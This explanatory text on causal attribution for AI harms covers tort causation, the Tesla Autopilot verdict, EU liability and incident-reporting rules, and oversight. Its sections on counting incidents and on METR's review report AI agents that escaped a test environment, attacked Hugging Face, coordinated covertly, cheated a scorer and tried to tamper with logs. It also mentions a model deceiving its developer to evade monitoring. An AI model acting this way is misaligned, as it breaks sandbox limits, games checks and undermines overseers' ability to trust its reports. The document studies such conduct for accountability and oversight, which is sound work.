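Under the but-for test, a court asks whether the harm would have happened without the wrongful part of the defendant's conduct, leaving the rest unchanged. This largely determines the comparison case. If the patient sues the vendor over a defective product, the comparison is with the same assistant recommending the right dose, which gives an attributable fraction of 80%. If she sues the hospital for using the assistant at all, the comparison is with clinicians dosing by hand, which gives 50%. A vendor that cites the 50% figure in defending the product claim is using the wrong comparison.

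Courts make an exception to the but-for test when each of several causes was enough to produce the harm. If two fires merge and burn down a house that either would have destroyed, neither fire is a but-for cause, so the test would clear both people who set them. The *Restatement (Third) of Torts*, an influential summary of American law, therefore treats each fire as a factual cause. The same rule would cover the infusion pump that received the same excessive rate from two AI agents.

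A different problem arises when only one party caused the harm and nobody knows which. In *Summers v. Tice* (1948), two hunters carelessly fired towards a third man, and a pellet hit him in the eye. The California Supreme Court held both liable unless one could prove that the shot wasn't his. A court might treat two companies the same way if either company's AI agent could have sent the instruction that caused the harm and neither company kept logs.

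Someone else's later act can also break the legal connection between the defendant's conduct and the harm. Carelessness that the defendant should have expected usually doesn't break it, so a vendor that knows clinicians skip checks will find it hard to avoid liability by blaming a skipped check. Deliberate acts break it more often, which is why the user's own decisions matter so much in the chatbot cases. Evidence that the assistant made clinicians complacent would also help the patient, because it suggests that the vendor could have foreseen the skipped check.

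In most civil cases, the claimant has to prove causation on the balance of probabilities, meaning that it is more likely than not. Recovery is usually all or nothing, so a patient who shows a 51% probability of causation recovers her full damages but would recover nothing at 49%.

### The doubling-of-risk test

The fraction of attributable risk (FAR) is above 0.5 exactly when the factor more than doubles the risk. Some courts have therefore treated a doubling of risk as the threshold for proving causation by statistics alone. In 1995, a US appeals court rejected claims that the morning-sickness drug Bendectin had caused birth defects, partly because the evidence didn't show that the drug had more than doubled the risk. In 2002, an English court dismissed claims over blood clots in women taking newer contraceptive pills after finding that these pills carried about 1.7 times the risk of older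 ones.

The hospital's figures give different results depending on the comparison and the amount of data:

| Evidence | FAR | Has the risk more than doubled? |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong dose against right dose | 0.80 | Yes, it is five times as high |
| The same, if patients given wrong doses were frailer | 0.60 | Yes, it is 2.5 times as high |
| Wrong dose against dosing by hand | 0.50 | No, it has exactly doubled |
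| Wrong dose against right dose, 1,000 orders in each group | 0.80 (0.57 to 0.91) | Yes, across the whole interval |
| Wrong dose against right dose, 250 orders in each group | 0.80 (0.10 to 0.96) | Probably, but the interval leaves it open |

At exactly 0.50 the evidence is evenly balanced, and the patient loses because she has the burden of proof.

The outcome in the last row depends largely on how sure the court wants to be about the risk ratio. By scientific standards, 250 orders are too few to establish a doubling, but a civil court only needs to find it more likely than not. A rough calculation from the same data gives about an 88% chance that the true ratio is above 2, assuming nothing else is known about it. A judge who insists that the whole interval lie above 2 demands much stronger proof than the ordinary civil standard. The judge might still have good reasons to distrust so small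 a sample, for example if staff reported injuries selectively.

A more basic objection is that a population-wide fraction isn't the probability for one person. The 0.80 is an average over injured patients, some of whom were almost certain to be harmed anyway, and this patient may be one of them. A court can also feel uneasy about holding a company liable on numbers alone. If a company runs 80% of the buses in a town and an unidentified bus is involved in an accident, few people would hold the company liable on the basis of that percentage alone.

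The objection is correct, but the fraction is still useful. Any estimate has to draw on what happens to people like her, and the investigator can choose a group that resembles her more closely. In the earlier example with two kinds of patient, the lower limit on the probability of necessity (PN) was 0.70 for frail patients and 0.97 for sturdy ones, so either kind of patient would win. Unlike the bus statistics, evidence from the incident itself, such as a replay in which the assistant misreads her weight again, also ties the error to her order.

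The test is much less fair to patients whose claims fail it. If wrong doses sometimes protect patients, the FAR is only a lower limit on PN, so a FAR of 0.40 doesn't show that causation was improbable. Courts are justified in treating a doubling of risk as one way to prove causation, but those that dismiss every claim below that threshold are assuming, usually without evidence, that the product never protected anyone.

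The all-or-nothing rule also produces total damages that don't match the harm caused. Of 40 patients injured after a wrong dose, 32 would have been unharmed with the right dose, but a vendor that loses every case pays all 40. If the doses had been set by hand, 20 of the 40 would have been unharmed. That is exactly half, which doesn't meet the doubling test, so under that comparison nobody pays for any of them.

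Some courts have looked for alternatives to the usual test for causation. In 2006, the Dutch Supreme Court upheld an award of 55% of damages to a smoker who had worked with asbestos and developed lung cancer, matching the estimated probability that asbestos was the cause. The UK Supreme Court went further in *Sienkiewicz v. Greif* (2011). It held an employer liable for a woman's mesothelioma, a cancer linked to asbestos, although the employer's asbestos had raised her risk by only 18%, a FAR of about 0.15. English courts have confined that rule to cases where science can't identify the source of the disease. In AI cases, a court will often be able to learn more about what happened from the vendor's logs.

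### Joint and several liability

Suppose a court awards the patient $1 million and assigns a third of the responsibility to the vendor and two-thirds to the hospital. Under joint and several liability, she can collect the full amount from either of them, and whoever pays can then try to recover the other's share. Under several liability, she can collect only about $333,000 from the vendor. If the hospital is bankrupt, its share of the loss falls on the vendor under the first rule and on the patient under the second.

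The fault percentages therefore matter much more to an injured person under several liability. Florida has mostly adopted that rule, and its juries can also assign fault to people who aren't defendants. Both rules affected the best-known American verdict about a driver-assistance system.

### Benavides v. Tesla

On the evening of 25 April 2019, George McGee was driving his Tesla Model S through Key Largo, Florida, with Autopilot switched on. Autopilot can steer and control speed, but the driver has to watch the road. McGee dropped his phone during a call and bent down to look for it with his foot on the accelerator. The car went through a stop sign and a flashing red light at about 62 mph in a 45 mph zone and hit a parked Chevrolet Tahoe. The Tahoe struck two people standing beside it, killing Naibel Benavides Leon, who was 22, and severely injuring her boyfriend, Dillon Angulo.

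McGee settled with Angulo and Benavides Leon's family, who then went to trial against Tesla alone. They argued that several defects had contributed to the crash. In its post-trial motion, Tesla (2025) answered each with a counterfactual of its own:

| Alleged defect | How it could have caused the crash | Tesla's answer |
|---|---|---|
| Autopilot worked on roads it wasn't designed for | With Autopilot unavailable, McGee might have watched the road | He knew the road well and would have driven just as recklessly |
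| Driver monitoring was too weak | A camera or a longer lockout might have kept him attentive | He had his hands on the wheel and was pressing the accelerator |
| Automatic braking ignored hazards outside the lane | The car could have braked for the Tahoe | No car sold in 2019 would have done so |
| Warnings were inadequate | Better ones might have corrected his trust in the system | He never read the manual and ignored alerts that night |

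Tesla concluded that McGee was the only but-for cause, citing his admission that he wouldn't have crashed if he had paid attention. That admission shows that his inattention was a but-for cause, but it doesn't rule out Autopilot as another. The evidence that no 2019 car would have braked is more useful to Tesla, since Florida law judges a design by what was possible when the company made it. But the argument for a longer lockout doesn't depend on whether the car could have braked.

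When a driver ignored repeated warnings, Autopilot shut itself off, which Tesla called a strikeout. The driver could turn it back on by shifting into park and then into drive. Marquette University Law School's *Tesla to Face Jury Trial over Autopilot Defects* reports that McGee had 23 strikeouts in the three months he owned the car, including one on the drive that ended in the crash. An expert for the plaintiffs testified that a longer lockout would have prevented the crash.

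A lockout for the rest of the trip would certainly have turned Autopilot off. It is much harder to know whether McGee would then have kept his eyes on the road. He told police that he had been "using cruise control", according to the news report *Benavides v. Tesla*, which suggests that he was relying on the car. But many drivers reach for a dropped phone in cars without a system like Autopilot. Tesla called the expert's opinion speculation, and the judge left the question to the jury.

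On 1 August 2025, the jury found that a defect in the car was a legal cause of the harm and that McGee's negligence was another. It put 67% of the responsibility on McGee and 33% on Tesla. According to Hanson Bridgett's *Tesla’s “Nuclear” Verdict* (2025), the jury valued the parents' loss at $59 million and Angulo's injuries at $70 million. Tesla owed 33% of each amount:

| | Total damages | Tesla's 33% |
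|---|---|---|
| Death of Benavides Leon | $59 million | $19.47 million |
| Injuries to Angulo | $70 million | $23.10 million |
| Compensatory damages | $129 million | $42.57 million |
| Punitive damages, against Tesla alone | | $200 million |
| **Tesla's total** | | **$242.57 million** |

The 33% was the jury's judgement of responsibility, not a measured causal share. If the plaintiffs were right about the facts, either an attentive driver or a better system would have prevented the crash and all of its harm. The jury could not have calculated a split of 67 and 33 from those facts. It also had to weigh a driver's carelessness against a product defect, which is a different kind of fault because a claimant can prove it without showing that the manufacturer was careless. Tesla's percentage equals the Shapley share of the hospital's assistant only by coincidence.

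Tesla complained that McGee's share should have been much closer to 100%. But the experiments with mock jurors suggest that another jury could easily have set his share ten points higher or lower, even if it agreed about everything else. Ten points would have changed Tesla's compensatory damages by $12.9 million.

Marquette University Law School's *Jury Awards $242 Million in First Verdict Against Tesla* points out that the result also depended on who was suing. Most people killed in Autopilot crashes have been the drivers. Most states bar claims by people who bear most of the fault, so a driver who was 67% at fault would have recovered nothing there. Tesla could therefore pay $43 million for one crash and nothing for another, even if a jury found the same defect and the same percentages of fault in both.

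In February 2026, Judge Beth Bloom refused Tesla's requests to overturn the verdict or hold a new trial, writing that the evidence "more than supports" the verdict (Insurance Journal, 2026). Tesla filed notice of an appeal on 16 March, according to its quarterly filing (Tesla, 2026). The case was still before the US Court of Appeals for the Eleventh Circuit in July, when several outside groups filed briefs supporting Tesla. The attorneys general of Florida, Alabama and Georgia joined them, according to Electrek's *Florida AG asks court to erase Tesla’s $243M Autopilot crash verdict*.

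Much of the appeal is about punitive damages, which courts award to punish a defendant. The Washington Legal Foundation (2026), a pro-business legal group, argues that they should not be awarded when a third party bore most of the fault and the plaintiffs sued only under strict liability, which requires no proof of carelessness. It adds that the jury made no specific findings about Tesla's moral culpability. However, Hanson Bridgett notes that the judge told jurors they could award punitive damages only if they found clear and convincing evidence of intentional misconduct or gross negligence. Tesla also relies on a 2025 decision in which a Florida appeals court rejected punitive damages over another fatal Autopilot crash.

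The 33% of fault that the jury assigned to Tesla could also affect the punitive damages, which Florida generally limits to three times compensatory damages. Tesla and the three states argue that the limit applies to Tesla's part of the compensatory damages, which would cap punitive damages at $127.7 million and make the punitive award too high. If the limit applies to the full $129 million instead, the cap is $387 million, well above the award. On Tesla's reading, each percentage point of fault that the jury assigned to it added $1.29 million in compensatory damages and up to $3.87 million in punitive damages.

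The *Brief of the Chamber of Commerce of the United States of America* (2026) argues that the verdict will discourage companies from adding safety features. It also warns that cars designed to brake for hazards outside the lane could stop for things that aren't there and cause other crashes. The second point is a reasonable argument about whether the design was defective, but it doesn't affect whether such braking would have saved Benavides Leon.

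### The European Union's new liability rules

The European Union's *Directive (EU) 2024/2853 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2024), usually called the Product Liability Directive, replaces rules from 1985. It applies to products placed on the market or put into service after 8 December 2026. The original text had 9 December, but the EU corrected it in May 2026. The old rules still apply to earlier products, so they would generally cover an assistant that a hospital installed in March 2026, unless the vendor later changed it substantially.

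The directive explicitly counts software as a product, except for free and open-source software developed or supplied outside a commercial activity. An injured person has to prove a defect, damage and a causal link between them, but not that the manufacturer was careless. A product is defective if it lacks the safety that people are entitled to expect or that the law requires. Courts have to consider the product's foreseeable use, the effect of other products likely to be connected to it, and any ability to keep learning after release. A product isn't defective just because a better version came out later, so a patient can't win solely by showing that the vendor's next update made fewer errors.

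Several provisions make the defect and the causal link easier to prove:

- **Disclosure.** If the claimant presents enough evidence to make her claim plausible, the court can order the defendant to disclose relevant evidence. The order has to be proportionate, and the court can protect trade secrets.
- **Presumed defect.** The court presumes a defect if the defendant fails to disclose that evidence, if the product broke mandatory safety rules meant to prevent this kind of harm, or if an obvious malfunction caused the damage in ordinary or foreseeable use.
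- **Presumed causal link.** Once there is a proven defect, the court presumes that it caused the damage if the damage is of a kind typical of that defect.
- **Excessive difficulty.** If technical or scientific complexity makes proof excessively difficult even after disclosure, the court presumes the defect, the causal link or both, as long as the claimant shows that what she can't fully prove is likely.

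The defendant can rebut any of these presumptions, which matter most when the evidence is close. Suppose the hospital's patient proves that the assistant misread her weight and that she suffered an injury typical of an overdose. The vendor then has to show that she would have been injured anyway. If the data come from only 250 orders in each group, the wide interval counts against the vendor rather than against her, as it would under the ordinary rule.

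According to Mondaq, the EU's Court of Justice ruled in 2017 that national courts could infer from serious, specific and consistent evidence that a vaccine was defective and had caused an illness, even without scientific agreement.

Under the directive's disclosure rule, a company that withholds relevant evidence risks a presumption that its product was defective. The rule addresses a problem seen in *Benavides*. Electrek reports that the judge sanctioned Tesla in October 2025 for "willful" violations, after an independent researcher recovered crash data that Tesla had told the plaintiffs didn't exist. But a claimant normally has three years to sue from the time she knew, or should have known, about the damage, the defect and the company responsible, and the logs may be gone before she sues.

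When several companies are liable for the same damage, the claimant can recover full compensation from any one of them. At the hospital, these companies could include the assistant's vendor and the supplier of a defective AI model built into it. Someone else's mistake, such as a clinician's skipped check, doesn't reduce what the vendor owes the patient, but the vendor can seek a contribution from that person or organisation afterwards where national law allows. The patient's own fault, or that of someone she is responsible for, can reduce the amount.

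Under this rule, if a court had found the same defect and the same causal link, McGee's carelessness could not have reduced Tesla's liability to Angulo or to Benavides Leon's family. Tesla would have owed them the full compensatory award instead of 33% of it, though the award itself would probably have been smaller in Europe, and the directive doesn't provide for punitive damages. Causal shares would matter only in any later dispute between Tesla and McGee.

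The directive covers only death, injury, medically recognised psychological harm, and some damage to property and data. Someone who lost only money because an AI system wrongly refused them a loan would have to rely on other laws. Manufacturers can escape liability by proving that nobody could have discovered the defect with the scientific knowledge of the time, although countries can choose to exclude this defence.

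The EU's 27 member states must write the directive into national law by 9 December 2026. Only Hungary had adopted its law by June 2026, and ten others had published drafts, according to Jones Day's *The Revised EU Product Liability Directive*. The drafts already differ. Sweden's government reads the presumptions as coming close to reversing the burden of proof, and Finland's draft leaves out the defence for undiscoverable defects. Most drafts don't define "excessive difficulty", so courts will have to decide how difficult an AI case must be to qualify. In a country that misses the deadline, a patient generally can't enforce the directive directly against a private company, though judges must interpret existing law in line with it as far as they can.

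### Fault claims and the "autonomous AI" defence

A hospital that only uses an assistant isn't normally its manufacturer, so a patient who blames the hospital has to prove fault under national law. In 2022 the European Commission proposed an AI Liability Directive to make such claims easier. If a claimant proved that the defendant had been at fault and that the AI system's output had caused the damage, the court could presume that the fault had led to the output. For example, a patient who proved that the hospital had entered her weight carelessly and that the recommended dose had injured her would not have had to prove how the careless entry produced the dose. In February 2025 the Commission announced that it would withdraw the proposal because it saw no prospect of agreement, and it did so that October.

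This leaves European patients with uneven rules. A patient harmed by a wrong dose could find it easy to hold the vendor liable, because the new presumptions apply to the vendor, and hard to hold the hospital liable, even if the hospital's decision to switch off the dose limit mattered nearly as much. A judgment against the vendor alone therefore doesn't show that the hospital contributed nothing.

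California's AB 316, which took effect in January 2026, bars defendants who developed, modified or used an AI system from arguing that the AI caused the harm autonomously. Without this rule, a company might try to place part of the blame on a system that can't pay damages. Claimants must still prove causation, and defendants can still present evidence about foreseeability or other people's fault. The hospital's vendor couldn't argue that the assistant chose the dose on its own, but it could still argue that the clinician should have caught the error.

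The AI LEAD Act, which Democrat Dick Durbin and Republican Josh Hawley introduced in the US Senate in 2025, would treat AI systems as products and let people sue developers in federal court over defective designs or inadequate warnings. The RISE Act, which Republican Cynthia Lummis introduced in the Senate the same year, would instead protect developers from many lawsuits when professionals such as doctors use their systems, provided that the developers publish information about how the systems work and where they fail.

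The AI LEAD Act would probably make it easier for the hospital's patient to sue the vendor, while the RISE Act could leave her with a claim only against the clinician or the hospital. The causes of her injury would be the same under both. Any bill that Congress hasn't passed when its current term ends in January 2027 will lapse, and its supporters will have to reintroduce it.

### Lliuya v. RWE

Courts have been considering attribution for longer in climate cases, where one defendant may have contributed only a tiny part of the cause. Saúl Luciano Lliuya, a farmer and mountain guide, lives below a glacial lake in Huaraz, Peru. In 2015 he sued RWE, a German energy company, saying global warming had increased the risk of the lake flooding his home. He asked RWE to pay 0.47% of the cost of flood protection, about €17,000, to match its estimated share of historical industrial emissions. The estimate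 later fell to 0.38%.

The Higher Regional Court in Hamm dismissed Lliuya's claim on 28 May 2025 because German law required a serious threat to his property, and the court's experts put the chance of a flood reaching his house within 30 years at about 1%. The judges therefore never had to decide whether climate change had raised that risk or how much of the increase RWE had caused. This means the case did not test attribution science in court, though it is sometimes described as having done so.

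The court decided some legal points that matter for later claims. It held that a large emitter could in principle have to pay towards protecting people from the effects of its emissions, even on another continent, and that RWE couldn't avoid liability simply because many others had emitted too. These statements weren't needed to dismiss the claim, and they don't bind other courts.

RWE's emissions would fall far short of a doubling-of-risk test, because removing them would hardly change the chance of a flood. Lliuya's claim avoided this problem by asking RWE to pay only in proportion to its emissions. That works for greenhouse gases because a tonne from one company warms the planet about as much as a tonne from another. The hospital's wrong dose, skipped check and missing limit have no common unit for dividing liability in this way.

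## Using causal findings in incident reporting and oversight

A court decides who pays for a past injury, while a regulator who learns of the same injury has to decide whether other patients are in danger. The regulator usually has to do this before anyone has estimated the probability of causation or worked out each party's share of responsibility. A regulator's mistakes can also do less harm than a court's. Wrongly warning hospitals to check the units on patients' weights takes a little staff time, whereas wrongly finding against the assistant's vendor makes an innocent company pay damages.

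With 250 orders in each group, the hospital's investigator estimated a fraction of attributable risk (FAR) of 0.80, with an interval from 0.10 to 0.96. A court might find that too uncertain, but it is easily enough for a regulator to issue a warning. Withdrawing the assistant from every hospital would require stronger evidence, because clinicians would go back to calculating doses by hand, and their errors would injure some patients too. The evidence a regulator needs depends on how much harm the measure would do if the finding were wrong.

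Regulators need the least evidence when they are only asking questions. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) reports that in November 2026 the European Commission asked OpenAI and Anthropic how many safety incidents they had had, where these had affected the EU, and what the companies had changed in response. The Commission could ask these questions without knowing how much of the harm each model caused.

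### Article 73 of the EU AI Act

The EU's AI Act defines a serious incident as an incident or malfunction of an AI system that "directly or indirectly leads to" certain harms. These are death, serious harm to health, property or the environment, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, and breaches of laws protecting fundamental rights. Under the AI Act's *Article 73*, the provider of a high-risk system, usually the company that developed it, has to report such incidents to national authorities:

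| Incident | When the provider has to report | Latest date after learning of the incident |
|---|---|---|
| Death | As soon as it establishes or suspects a causal link | 10 days |
| Disruption of critical infrastructure, or a widespread infringement of EU law | Immediately | 2 days |
| Other serious incidents | As soon as it establishes a causal link or a reasonable likelihood of one | 15 days |

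A vendor is unlikely to collect data on 1,000 comparable orders in 15 days, so the provider may send an incomplete report first and finish it later.

The Commission's *Draft Guidance Article 73 AI Act* interprets the phrase "directly or indirectly". A malfunction is a cause if the harm "in its concrete form" would not have occurred without it, or probably would not have. This is the but-for test, with the same system without the malfunction as the comparison. Indirect causes also count. In one of the Commission's examples, an AI system misreads a medical image, a physician relies on that reading and makes the wrong diagnosis, and the patient is harmed.

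The phrase "in its concrete form" helps with preemption. Suzy's throw passes the test because Billy's rock would have broken the bottle slightly later and in a different way. It doesn't help when two AI agents each send an infusion pump the same excessive rate, so each provider could conclude that it had nothing to report. The Commission could close this gap by adding the exception that courts make for two merging fires.

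The draft also excludes incidents caused by users' "unexpected errors", and a provider could cite this exclusion as a reason not to report. But complacency is predictable, so the hospital assistant's vendor would find it hard to call a skipped check unexpected.

This paragraph assumes that the assistant isn't a medical device. If the wrong dose kept a patient in hospital longer, the harm was serious by the draft's standard. The probability of necessity (PN) was at least 0.80 compared with the right dose, or 0.60 if the patients given wrong doses were frailer, so the harm probably would not have occurred without the error. The hospital would have to tell the vendor within 24 hours, and the vendor would have to report. The draft counts software updates among the changes that can spoil a later investigation, so the vendor would have to notify the authorities before releasing a corrected version,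 but it wouldn't need their permission.

Software that recommends doses for individual patients would normally be a medical device in the EU. Article 73 covers only breaches of fundamental rights for such devices, and injuries are handled under the medical device rules. Those rules count "use-error due to ergonomic features" as an incident, so confident wording that led clinicians to skip checks might be reportable even without a software error. According to the draft, Article 73 doesn't apply at all to AI systems built into cars or aircraft, so it wouldn't cover a crash like the one in Tempe.

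### Whether the duty already applies

The Act required the European Commission to issue guidance by 2 August 2025. The Commission issued a draft that September and invited comments until 7 November (*Commission issues draft guidance and reporting template on serious AI incidents*, 2025). It does not appear to have published a final version since.

In July 2026 the EU also postponed many of the Act's rules for high-risk systems. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) cites late technical standards and slow preparation by national authorities as reasons. According to Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*, the postponement covers sections 1 to 3 of the Act's third chapter. Those sections now apply from 2 December 2027 for systems on the Act's list of high-risk uses, such as hiring and credit scoring.

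Article 73 is in a different chapter. Abreu Advogados' *Digital Omnibus Regulation on AI* gives 2 August 2026 as the general start date for provisions that didn't yet apply, so the reporting duty may already be in force. But the duty covers only high-risk systems, and the EU postponed the sections that contain the rules for classifying systems as high-risk, so few providers are likely to have to report under Article 73 before December 2027.

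Providers of the most powerful general-purpose models have a separate duty to report serious incidents to the EU's AI Office. In July 2026, OpenAI's models escaped a test environment and broke into part of the infrastructure of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. Bastians and Herbosch (2026) write in *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* that OpenAI disclosed the incident to the AI Office. They think it was reportable but future incidents may not be.

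The EU's definition also requires actual harm. If the hospital's dose limit had blocked the wrong dose, nobody would have had to report the assistant's error under Article 73, although the error would have been the same. Sidhu and colleagues explain that California's law goes further by requiring developers to report some events that only raise the risk of a catastrophe, such as a model deceiving its developer to get around monitoring.

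### Safety, company and criminal investigations

Under international aviation rules, the sole purpose of an accident investigation is to prevent accidents, not to assign blame. US law also keeps the NTSB's conclusions about probable cause out of lawsuits for damages. These rules let people admit mistakes with less fear of the consequences and give investigators less reason to stop at the person who acted last. In the Tempe crash, the NTSB looked well beyond the operator, the only person held criminally liable.

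Company investigators usually know the system best and can start at once. Anthropic was able to replay its own models, and withdrew an explanation that had been more favorable to them. But companies also have reasons to hide what they find. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (Trout, Koyejo and colleagues, 2026) warns that firms facing liability sometimes prefer lawyers to safety engineers, and suppress forensic findings that could be evidence of negligence. The paper says this has already happened in cyber insurance.

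Courts and prosecutors can force companies to hand over evidence. Hoffmann (2025), in *The Mechanisms of AI Harm*, a study for Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), describes an algorithm that Arkansas used to decide how many hours of home care disabled people received. Many people's hours fell sharply although their health hadn't changed. Neither the state agency nor the vendor found the software's errors, which affected more than 19% of recipients, until a lawsuit forced them to inspect it. A purely voluntary system might never have found them. But people who fear prosecution tend to say as little as possible, and a prosecutor has little reason to pursue causes that aren't crimes.

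The best arrangement is probably a safety body with the legal power to obtain records, whose conclusions nobody can use in court. Courts and prosecutors could still gather the underlying facts themselves. Current proposals cover parts of this:

- METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, wants companies to log incidents in which agents act against their developers' or users' intentions, and to have the most serious ones investigated in depth (The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*).
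- Trout and colleagues want mandatory disclosure of severe incidents, along with a voluntary, anonymised US database modelled on the one NASA runs for aviation.
- An open letter to EU leaders, which Uuk summarises, asks them to build the capacity to verify companies' claims and to back an international Technology Stability Board for AI, as Canada has proposed.

### METR's access to OpenAI's records

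Outside researchers reviewed the Hugging Face incident in 2026. Two METR employees and one from Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, spent a total of six days at OpenAI's premises, according to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). They found that agents in separate test environments had coordinated the attack over several days through an unsanctioned message board.

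Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, adds that about 1,200 agents were involved. Within four hours, they had developed a way to cheat on the hacking test they were taking. They then worked together to get the scorer to accept the cheating, and tried to tamper with logs. An investigator who replayed a single agent without the message board could easily have missed how the agents affected each other.

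OpenAI defined the period in scope as 7 to 13 July. As in the Cruise crash, the starting point matters, because an analysis that begins on 7 July takes OpenAI's earlier decisions as given, including how it isolated the tests. OpenAI could also redact the report, though METR stated that, except where noted, OpenAI had removed nothing important to METR's conclusions. Such statements should be standard, because without them readers can't tell whether reviewers ruled out a cause or the company removed it.

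OpenAI published its own findings on the same day as the outside reviewers, so readers could compare them. Forlini (2026) noted in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face* that OpenAI still hadn't disclosed everything. Six days is also very little time to examine more than a thousand agents. Under METR's broader proposal, somebody would have to decide which incidents are the most serious. If companies decide, they may leave out the most embarrassing ones, so a regulator should be able to pick some cases.

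### Counting incidents

Hoffmann reports that the AI Incident Database had collected more than 1,200 incidents by October 2025. The database includes any "alleged harm or near harm event" in which an AI system is "implicated", according to the definition Sidhu and colleagues quote, so the total isn't a count of harms that AI caused. Other databases use different definitions, and nobody has settled whether a failure that recurs in 50 hospitals is one incident or 50.

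Suppose the hospital's assistant recommends doses for 100,000 orders, all with the check done and the dose limit on, and gets 1,000 of them wrong. At the rates in the original table, 99 patients are harmed after a right dose and 2 after a wrong one. A database of every injury in which the assistant recommended the dose would contain 101 cases, but correcting the assistant's errors would have prevented only one.

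Counts also depend on who notices and reports incidents. Hoffmann warns that the AI Incident Database relies on journalism, so it overrepresents incidents that attract attention. Sidhu and colleagues cite a study of generative AI cloud services in which people, not automated monitors, reported 38.3% of incidents. A rising count can mean that systems are getting worse, that more people use them, or that more people are looking for incidents. Trout and colleagues try to account for growth in usage by comparing an index of incidents with an index of usage, but acknowledge biases in both.

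Databases are more useful for finding out how harm happens. Hoffmann identified six mechanisms from more than 200 incidents, then checked them against a random sample of 200:

| Mechanism | What happens | Possible remedy |
|---|---|---|
| Harm by design | The developer builds the system to do harm | Ban the use, or limit it to lawful purposes |
| Misuse | A user turns the system to harmful ends | Restrict outputs or access |
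| Attack | Someone compromises the system | Avoid relying on a single input |
| AI failure | The system makes an error or is biased | Test it, and let people challenge its decisions |
| Failure of human oversight | A person doesn't catch the problem | Design the task around human attention |
| Integration harm | A working system does harm in an unsuitable setting | Change where or how people use it |

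The hospital's incident involved both an AI failure and a failure of human oversight. A database that allowed only one label per incident would hide how the two interacted.

Complete records from one system can reveal causes that single cases don't. Hoffmann describes voice-recognition software that an English-testing company used to detect people who sat exams for others. Two employees had to agree before the company declared a flagged result invalid. Any one flag might have looked reasonable, but the software flagged 97% of recordings over three years. The employees still declared more than half of the flagged tests invalid, and the British government cancelled thousands of visas. Anyone who checked the overall rate would have seen that the software was faulty and the human check wasn't working.

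Reporting forms could make pooled data more useful for studying causes. According to Sidhu and colleagues, the Commission's template covers what went wrong and the likely cause. The OECD's framework also covers whether the AI system was a direct cause or a contributing factor, and has categories such as overreliance and human error. Forms should also record the comparison case. Otherwise, one hospital might compare the assistant with a corrected version while another compares it with dosing by hand, and an analyst pooling their reports would combine answers to different questions.

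### How insurers investigate causes

An insurer investigates an incident partly to decide whether the policy covers it. Trout and colleagues consider a policy that excludes losses caused by the underlying AI model, which another company may have supplied. The claims adjuster would need to find out whether that model or the policyholder's own engineering more likely caused the loss. Trout and colleagues suggest running the same prompts on the model without the policyholder's software, and checking the system prompt, the retrieved documents and any data used for further training.

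If an insurance policy's coverage depends on whether the vendor's engineering or the underlying model was mainly responsible for an incident, replaying the incident without the system prompt is useful but may not settle the question, because both can be causes. Suppose a hospital assistant's system prompt says that all weights are in kilograms, and the model accepts an adult weight of 180 without comment. In the replay, the model asks for the unit, which suggests that the vendor's engineering was at fault. But another model might have questioned the weight even with the same system prompt, which suggests that the model was at fault. Both were but-for causes, so the policy should state whether it pays when an excluded cause and a covered one interact. The insurer also saves money if it finds the excluded cause, so the policyholder should be able to repeat the test.

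Trout and colleagues want insurers to encourage or require structured forensic reports as a condition of settling major claims. The reports would cover, among other things, system factors, contextual factors and cognitive errors, the three groups of causes in *Incident Analysis for AI Agents*. Investigators would also examine organisational decisions, as they do in aviation. The proposal comes partly from people who sell or plan to sell AI insurance, but it has a good precedent in the Closed Claims Project, which pooled medical malpractice data. Trout and colleagues credit that project with safety practices that helped to reduce deaths sharply. Claims data can take more than a year to reach the people who set prices and standards, which is a problem for AI because the model may have changed by then.

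### Choosing what to fix

The cause with the largest share isn't necessarily the best one to fix. In the hospital's worst orders, the skipped check had the largest Shapley share, but the cheapest repair was elsewhere. The costs and success rates below are invented:

| Repair | Cause's Shapley share | How often the repair works | Injuries prevented per 1,000 orders | Cost | Cost per injury prevented |
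|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A second clinician checks every dose | 37% | 60% | 20.4 | $30,000 | $1,470 |
| The assistant rejects weights without a unit | 33% | 90% | 28.8 | $20,000 | $690 |
| The hospital switches the dose limit back on | 30% | 95% | 28.5 | $1,000 | $35 |

The number of injuries each repair prevents is the corresponding removal effect (34, 32 or 30 per 1,000) multiplied by how often the repair works. This calculation does not use the Shapley shares.

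The hospital should start with the dose limit, then recalculate how many injuries the other fixes would prevent. If the limit always worked, injuries would fall from 40 to 10 per 1,000. Correcting the dose would then prevent 7 injuries per 1,000 instead of 32, and restoring the check would prevent 8 instead of 34.

It should also find out why somebody switched the limit off. If the limit produced too many false warnings, clinicians will soon ignore it again. Improving human checks can be just as uncertain. Hoffmann cites research in which explanations of an AI system's output sometimes worsened users' biases and people who knew more about AI sometimes distrusted good advice.

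A regulator might reasonably choose a different repair than the hospital would. Switching on one hospital's dose limit protects only its own patients, while correcting the assistant protects patients at every hospital that uses it. In hospitals where clinicians check doses and the limit is on, the correction prevents only 1 injury per 1,000 wrong doses. But across 50,000 wrong doses at such hospitals, it prevents 50 injuries, and the vendor pays for it only once.

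### A model finding

The hospital's investigator could report her main finding like this:

| Part | Wording |
|---|---|
| Comparison | The same kind of order with the right dose, the check still skipped and the dose limit still off |
| Estimate | Wrong doses raised injuries from 8 to 40 per 1,000 orders. At least 80% of the injuries after a wrong dose would not have happened with the right one |
| Interval | 57% to 91% for the 80% figure (95% interval, from 1,000 orders in each group) |
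| Evidence | Injury records, and replays in which the assistant repeated the error in 60 of 100 runs with the weight in pounds and 3 of 100 with it in kilograms |
| Other causes | Doing the check would have prevented 34 of the 40 injuries, and switching on the limit 30. These overlap with the injuries that the right dose would have prevented |
| Limits | The estimate assumes that patients given right and wrong doses were equally ill. If those given wrong doses were frailer, it could be nearer 60%. It doesn't compare the assistant with dosing by hand |

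The row on other causes is meant to keep readers from assuming that the 80% leaves only 20% for the hospital. The investigator should put her recommended repairs in a separate part of the report, so that a reader who disagrees with her about costs can still use the finding.
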